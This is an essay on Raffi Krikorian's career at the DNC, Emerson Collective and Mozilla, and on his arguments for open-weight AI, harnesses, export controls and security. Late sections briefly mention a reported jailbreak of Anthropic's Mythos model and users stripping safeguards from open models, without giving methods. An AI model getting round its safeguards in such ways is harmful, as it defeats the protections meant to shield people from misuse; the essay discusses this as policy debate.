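State leaders approved a compromise on 13 February 2019, infotel.ca (2019) reported. Under it, the party would license its files to an independent for-profit exchange through a committee chaired by Perez and Martin. Jen O'Malley Dillon, a Democratic strategist, would run the exchange, and Howard Dean, a former DNC chair, would head its board. Months earlier, Dean had said of the Democratic Party as an institution, "I think you should ignore it," though he also told Bloomberg that the party would be fine if Krikorian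 could do whatever he wanted.

The exchange was live in 41 states during the 2020 election cycle, according to a DNC list of achievements in Democracy in Action's *Democratic National Committee*. Krikorian deserves little credit for the settlement. CBS News identified Mary Beth Cahill, an adviser to Perez, as the lead negotiator, and HuffPost's long account of the fight does not mention Krikorian.

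When he left that spring, the warehouse was just coming into use and the exchange had not started. In some of its online operations, the DNC was still only as secure as its weakest state party. Many Democrats also remained hostile to the committee. Early on, programmers who had worked for Sanders had given Krikorian a long list of ways it had obstructed them. "I probably didn't do enough research about how much people would hate me," he told Bloomberg. He stayed on as an adviser through the 2020 election.

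### Why the 2018 results are a poor measure

Democrats won the House in November 2018 while still using Vertica, because its replacement was not ready. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and candidates, money and Trump's unpopularity all affected the result. The DNC supported the campaigns but did not control their messages. Officials had partly credited a new data system for the party's victories in 2006.

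The DNC ran a smaller trial in Alabama before the special Senate election of December 2017. It identified about 250,000 voters whom the campaign had not contacted and texted some of them to encourage them to vote. Krikorian said that the people who got messages voted at a higher rate than those who did not. The trial could have been more informative, but a spokesperson declined to give the figures, and without them, or an account of how the DNC chose the recipients, outsiders cannot judge the effect. The Democrat, Doug Jones, won by about 22,000 votes. Even if the DNC had texted all 250,000 people and raised their turnout by one percentage point, that would have added only 2,500 voters.

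### Was he the first CTO?

Emerson Collective's biography calls Krikorian the DNC's "first-ever" chief technology officer. His own website and Aspen Digital also say he was the first, but he or his employer probably supplied all three biographies. The DNC's announcement, *Tom Perez Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (2017), calls him "new" but doesn't say he was the first.

He was probably the first person to hold that exact title. Andrew Brown, who ran the committee's technology at the time of the hack, was its technology director. The job itself existed earlier, as the data warehouse of 2006 shows, but its rank and scope changed in 2017. The DNC put Krikorian on its senior leadership team, and the job listing covered "all technical aspects of the DNC", Fortune reported.

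### Emerson Collective

In 2019 Krikorian returned to California to join Emerson Collective as a managing director, and later became its CTO. Laurene Powell Jobs founded the organisation, which works on education, immigration, the environment and health. It is a company rather than a conventional charitable foundation, so it can invest for profit as well as give money away. It also owns a majority of The Atlantic, which published his essay about the Tesla crash.

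Krikorian's work at Emerson Collective is much harder to assess than his work at Twitter or the DNC. According to Emerson's biography of him, he worked with all its teams and partners on data, tools and product design, and helped make it a "truly data-curious organization". The biography does not name a system his engineers built, its users or any measured result.

The Emerson biography is more specific about his board seats at TUMO, Medic and the Community Tech Alliance. TUMO, which began in Armenia, gives free after-school lessons in technology and the arts to 50,000 young people in several countries. Medic works on health in hard-to-reach places. The Community Tech Alliance tries to stop progressive organisations from rebuilding the same systems every election cycle, the problem Krikorian had worked on at the DNC. His board seats are not evidence that he or Emerson's engineers built these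 programmes. In 2023, Digiday's *Emerson Collective’s Raffi Krikorian explains why he’s technically optimistic* also described him as chief executive of SpeakEasy AI, a conversational AI company that the Emerson biography does not mention.

### Regulating AI

Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic* is the best record of Krikorian's thinking in these years. It began in 2023 with a series on AI and later added a newsletter. He mostly asked questions, and many of the firmest opinions came from his guests.

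In an episode on how to regulate AI, Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat, argued for a new federal agency with expert staff to oversee the largest digital platforms. He expected Congress to deal with one harm and then move on, while an agency could keep up. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, thought the European Union's AI Act showed the danger of this approach. Companies, he said, would need permission from a bureaucracy that had yet to write the rules. He wanted Congress to protect the average person from harm without preventing productivity gains.

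Krikorian did not choose between them. He told Obernolte it was unclear whether the government could work this out, and he wanted the benefits of AI, including self-driving cars and computer tutors for his children. After interviewing the political scientist Ian Bremmer, he was more convinced that regulation would need global coordination.

Krikorian suggested that society should agree on its values before companies release such systems. Bremmer doubted that values were the problem. He said technology executives have much the same values as other people but spend nearly all their effort on staying ahead of competitors, so regulators should make companies pay for the harm they cause. Krikorian restated this as a problem with incentives rather than with the people building the systems. Bremmer had the better argument, because an agreement on values does little to restrain a company that expects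 to lose its market by waiting. The episode returns to shared values near the end, without settling who would define them or how to enforce them.

Krikorian also asked Bremmer who was responsible when a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode crashed, and mentioned that he drove a Tesla himself. Bremmer answered that self-driving cars had far fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, but this did not settle who should pay. After his own crash, Krikorian argued that carmakers should share the liability.

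Another guest, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. He said much of it was basic engineering, such as testing that a system works before using it on people. Krikorian suggested the document was making up for designers who had not thought these things through, and Venkatasubramanian agreed.

### Privacy, concentration and cameras

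In 2017, before he joined Emerson, Krikorian told Giles that social platforms should show who paid for political advertisements and how much, and that formal rules were needed too. He also wanted national standards for voting machines, with paper trails and open source software that outsiders could verify.

In the same interview he said he hoped AI would help the party to "segment audiences on a scale that's not been done before". That goal is in tension with his later interest in data privacy, which he discussed on the podcast with guests including Representative Anna Eshoo and the writer Cory Doctorow. Voter registration records are largely public, but privacy advocates worry about the kind of profile a party builds when it combines them with purchased data and predictions about each person.

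He also wrote an essay arguing that America's future in AI depends on decentralisation rather than on consolidation among large companies. Bremmer had raised a difficulty with decentralisation in 2023, which was that a company can restrict what people do with its chatbot but not what they do with a similar model on a laptop. He saw no regulatory fix for criminals who ran such models, and expected governments to need to spend more on defence, as they had with cybersecurity.

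In *The Wolves Closest to the Sled*, Krikorian argued that self-driving cars are turning cities into networks of private surveillance. The cars need to record their surroundings to drive, and pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot refuse the company's terms. The concern also applies to the Uber fleet he helped launch in Pittsburgh. How serious the risk is depends on how long a company keeps the recordings, whether it can search them for a particular person, and when it must give them to the police. Limits on storage and access could therefore remove much of the danger while leaving the cameras on the cars.

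## Mozilla and the case for open AI, from 2023

Mozilla is a group of organisations. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. MZLA makes the Thunderbird email program, Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups, and Mozilla.ai builds open source AI software. Krikorian joined the Foundation's board in 2023 and Mozilla.ai's in 2024, while he was still at Emerson Collective. Mozilla then named him chair of Mozilla.ai's board.

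On 29 September 2025, Mozilla announced Krikorian as its first CTO for the whole group. He would lead its work on trustworthy and open source AI and report to its president, Mark Surman. According to Mozilla, Firefox kept its own CTO, Bobby Holley, so Krikorian does not run engineering for the group's best-known product.

Much of Krikorian's job seems to be coordination. In *The End of the Internet As We Know It*, a conference interview, he described a monthly council where Mozilla's technical leaders compare what has worked. Their teams follow very different rules about AI. At Firefox, AI is a tool and humans commit the code, while Mozilla.ai has whole code bases that a person barely looks at. Krikorian said he was fine with this variety. He also has to help Mozilla find new income, because much of its revenue comes from a search deal with Google.

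Mozilla.ai built the main tools released so far under the AI strategy. Its any-llm library lets a program call models from many providers in the same way, so a developer can change provider without rewriting the program. Another library, any-guardrail, combines different companies' guardrails, which are filters that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. Krikorian credited any-guardrail to Mozilla.ai in Artifacts' August 2026 interview *Open it up*. His own experiment, Morph, explores recording the prompts, reasons and tests behind a change to a program, so that a developer could later rerun them on a better model.

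### "Owners, not renters"

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, even if its maker keeps the training data and code private. People can use a closed model only through its maker's service. Krikorian's slogan "owners, not renters", also the name of his newsletter, means that people should control the AI they use instead of leasing it from a few companies.

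Krikorian starts from incentives. A search page shows ten links and the user picks one, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer, and a sponsor may have paid for it. In *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness* (2026), he told Hendrix about a study from Princeton and the University of Washington in which chatbots tended to recommend sponsored products. In August he attributed what seems to be the same study to the University of Maryland.

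The effect is real but easy to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the four experiments of what appears to be that study on twelve models and reproduced its central result for one of them. Adding a user instruction of about thirty tokens (word fragments) then removed the effect in all twelve. The paper's conclusion singled out harmful sponsored products for policymakers as the exception.

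Chatbots also differ in how firmly they recommend things. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to shopping questions. When recommending products, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for Google's Gemini and 2 per cent for the AI summaries in Google Search. These results support Krikorian's worry about single answers much more for ChatGPT than for Google, though a stated preference is not evidence that anyone paid for it.

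His second concern is who holds a chatbot's memory of its user. He told Artifacts that someone who uses ChatGPT for a week and then switches to Claude is "talking to an amnesiac", because the first company still holds everything the user has explained. People therefore lose more by switching the longer they stay with one company. Krikorian wants users to hold this history themselves, in a format that any model can read. The idea is similar to the thinking behind Internet 0, whose light bulbs worked without anyone's server.

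Control also depends on the harness, the software around a model that sends it requests, gives it tools and acts on its answers. A simple harness repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) gave the example of two developers who use the same open model, one to build a scam-call operation and the other to build a nurse-advice line. He compared closed harnesses to tractors that farmers had bought but could not repair because the manufacturer controlled the software. He advised developers to use open harnesses, store memory in portable formats, and keep a second model ready to switch to.

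He told Hendrix that adding a good harness makes the same model about 10 to 20 per cent better at coding tasks. He did not name the tests or say whether he meant percentage points, but a gain of that size would still be large. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of AI agents, and the best open model scored 67.9. But closed models can use better harnesses too, so harnesses alone do not close the gap between open and closed models.

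A reader of the Artifacts interview found a weakness in the advertising example. A sponsored link usually comes from hidden instructions that the operator adds to the user's request, or from the software that finds and ranks products, and publishing a model's weights reveals neither. Krikorian's comparison with Firefox therefore fails if only the weights are published, since Firefox's source code is the whole browser.

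Krikorian had already said at the conference that open weights were not enough, and that people also need to see the training data, the evaluations and the later stages of training. That list leaves out the operator's instructions. His argument about the harness is a better reply, because someone who runs both an open model and an open harness can read every instruction the model receives, while someone who uses an open model through a company's website cannot.

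Ownership is also expensive. Krikorian uses Hermes, an open source harness, to check his calendar and log his lunch from a photograph, and has set it up so that it cannot send email for him. He told Hendrix that this costs about $1,500 a month. Although he owned the harness, he apparently still rented most of the computing at that point. Moving the model from a remote data centre to his laptop might reduce the monthly cost to $50, which he thought was still too much for most people.

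### The 2026 report

Mozilla published its first *State of Open Source AI* report on 14 July 2026. It drew on public filings, the Linux Foundation, and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. It also used a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, which the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May. Mozilla's announcement gives the number of developers as "950+", probably because the comparison by company size used only the 954 professionals among them.

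SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the main results:

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| The same, at small businesses | 53% | 54% |
| The same, at large enterprises | 57% | 73% |

Half of the developers used both open and closed models. Those using open models had trouble with deployment, scaling, maintenance, and the cost of managing their own servers, but few complained about the models' performance. A closed model's maker does most of this work for its customers. SlashData argued that if developers only lacked money or expertise, large companies would do much better than small companies with open models, as they do with closed ones. It attributed the problems to missing or immature tools around the models. Krikorian makes the same diagnosis when he says that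 open AI needs its "rounded corners", meaning the ease of use that Apple gave the iPhone.

Krikorian overstated the drop-off. In August he said that 70 per cent of developers had tried open source AI and only about 30 per cent of those had reached production, or 21 per cent of all developers. The published figures give about 40 per cent. He also said that the rest had switched to closed models, but many developers were using both by choice, and some may still have been testing.

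Krikorian's statement that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work" is too broad, because the figure covers only tokens that pass through OpenRouter. That leaves out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude, and anyone running a model on a laptop. Business Standard (2026) explained that open models handle a disproportionate share of coding and agent work, where one task can use an enormous number of tokens, while closed models dominate ordinary chat. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, written for MIT's business school, Eastwood reported an earlier estimate that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage. Mozilla put open models' share of revenue at only 4 per cent. Krikorian blames lock-in for much of the gap between usage and revenue, but open models' lower price per token would produce part of it anyway.

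### A sixth of the cost, or a fiftieth?

On his website, mehack, Krikorian writes that open models match closed ones "at a sixth of the cost", but in the August interview he said they were "around 50 times cheaper". The first figure compares open and closed models at one time, and it agrees with Eastwood's report that closed models cost users six times as much on average. The second is the fall in the cost of running AI models over three years, which was roughly 50-fold according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026). Krikorian seems to have confused the two in the interview, so a sixth is the better figure for comparing open and closed models.

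That figure is an average, and buyers of the best models save less. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2. Heavy users can save more by running models on their own hardware, and Krikorian said Pinterest had saved $10 million in one quarter by switching to open models. He guessed that buying hardware starts to save money at between 10 million and 100 million tokens a month.

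Some individuals may be financially better off renting for now. A Mozilla.ai engineer estimated that a $200 subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, covered work that would cost about $6,000 at Anthropic's per-token prices. Krikorian expects such subscriptions to become more expensive once the AI companies go public, as rides did after Uber and Lyft went public.

### How close the models are

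Mozilla announced that the performance gap between open and closed models had "narrowed to just 3%", and Krikorian's website says that open models "match" closed ones. The report's exact average was 3.3 per cent, and according to Civic Tech Field Guide the gap had recently widened from zero. The gap was also much larger than average on hard agent tasks.

Other estimates of the gap are in months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the best closed ones, and adds that the lag has been about the same for several years. Krikorian said at the conference that the rest of the world was only a couple of months behind the leading models.

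It is therefore wrong to say that open models "match" closed ones on the hardest work, but Krikorian's case does not need full parity. He expects companies to keep buying closed models for the most difficult tasks and wants open ones for routine work, such as managing a calendar, where being a few months behind hardly matters. Many of the best open models come from China, which is more awkward for his case. He calls this a "concentration risk", and people who download the models still depend on a few laboratories to release the next ones.

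### Mythos and the flaws in Firefox

In April 2026 the New York Times published Krikorian's essay on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had given early access to a small group of organisations, including the Firefox team, which fixed in a single release 271 bugs that the model had found. Some of the flaws Mythos found in Firefox had been there for decades.

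Krikorian argued that a kind of truce had protected the internet, because writing software was hard and so was finding holes in it. AI has made both much easier. A dentist can now describe a website and have an agent build it without knowing whether it is secure, while attackers can search old code for mistakes that generations of programmers missed.

Much of that old code is open source, and very few people maintain it. He counted three for FFmpeg, which processes video for browsers and streaming services, and one for cURL, which fetches data from the web and runs even on his son's PlayStation. He expects AI to fix the flaws eventually, but attackers may exploit them first. After programmers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, the payments company Stripe updated its systems within a day, but Krikorian is sure some servers still have not been updated. He wants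 companies that depend on open source code to contribute money or engineers' time. Anthropic had pledged about $4 million, which he called both a lot of money and "kind of like pennies".

By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6 per cent. Krikorian acknowledged that most of the flaws did not give attackers a ready-made way to break in. The numbers support his view that there are now too few people to check and repair code.

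### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, about Mythos and a more restricted version called Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even its own employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, saying it could not otherwise comply in time.

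Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* analysed it, though Reuters had seen a copy of the letter. By the end of June, Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

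In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian objected first to the government's process. Anthropic said that officials had described to it, only verbally, a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around the model's safeguards) that also worked on other public models. David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Krikorian wanted the government to state a threshold in advance, give its reasons in writing, let the company contest the decision, and have independent experts check it. This argument is the best part of the essay because it holds even if the models were as dangerous as officials feared.

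His claim that the shutdown did not improve safety is less well supported. He argued that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and that other models already had similar abilities. In a simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and an early version of Mythos in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. GPT-5.5 is also a closed American model, so the government could have restricted it in the same way. The Chinese open models released that week would be better evidence, but he gave no comparable results for them and conceded that they did not prove parity.

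The security expert Bruce Schneier gave Krikorian some support. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes Schneier's view that better harnesses give other models similar capabilities and that open models are less than a year behind. On that estimate, a control could still delay attackers by months. Krikorian accepted that a control might buy "friction and time" but wrote that "friction is not safety".

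His April essay implies, though, that maintainers need time, with 94 per cent of the reported flaws still unpatched. But the June order took the tool away from them too. Giving defenders access while withholding it from others would make better use of the delay. Krikorian had made a similar point to Hendrix in early June, calling for wider access for "the right people under the right measures".

### Weights that nobody can recall

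Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open source AI was on a "very dangerous path". A company can watch for abuse of a closed model and cut off users who abuse it, but once it publishes a model's weights, it can do neither and cannot take back the copies.

Krikorian replied in July 2026 that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared "were never customers". He added that most of the leading open-weight laboratories are outside Washington's reach and that two million open models are already on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. He is right that no government can recall those models. But criminals do sign up for commercial services, so monitoring has some value. The existence of earlier models also does not settle whether a laboratory should release a much more dangerous one, since each release is a new decision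 and cannot be reversed.

Open models' lag behind closed models provides some protection. Astral Codex Ten argues that the six-month lag gives society time to see a danger in closed models and prepare for it. That helps only if people use the time, and the patching figures are not encouraging.

Users can also modify an open model to remove its safeguards. When Artifacts raised this, Krikorian said that a ban would not stop bad actors and would leave everyone else ignorant of what the models can do. He preferred to develop open guardrails and detection tools. His point about ignorance is reasonable, but guardrails do not answer the objection, because a library such as any-guardrail protects a developer who chooses to install it, and an attacker running a model on their own computer can leave it out. Detection tools are more promising because defenders can run them on their own systems. Krikorian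 told Hendrix that lawyers immediately bring up child sexual abuse material when he advocates open models. He answered with the benefits of transparency and called the issue a "gray zone", but did not say how to prevent the abuse.

In his July essay, Krikorian also remarked that the loudest safety arguments came when models were becoming cheap and competition was moving to the harness. But by Krikorian's own account, Amodei gave his warning three years earlier. Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Mozilla had just signed an open letter against over-restricting open models, along with Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The letter was promoted by Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run these models.
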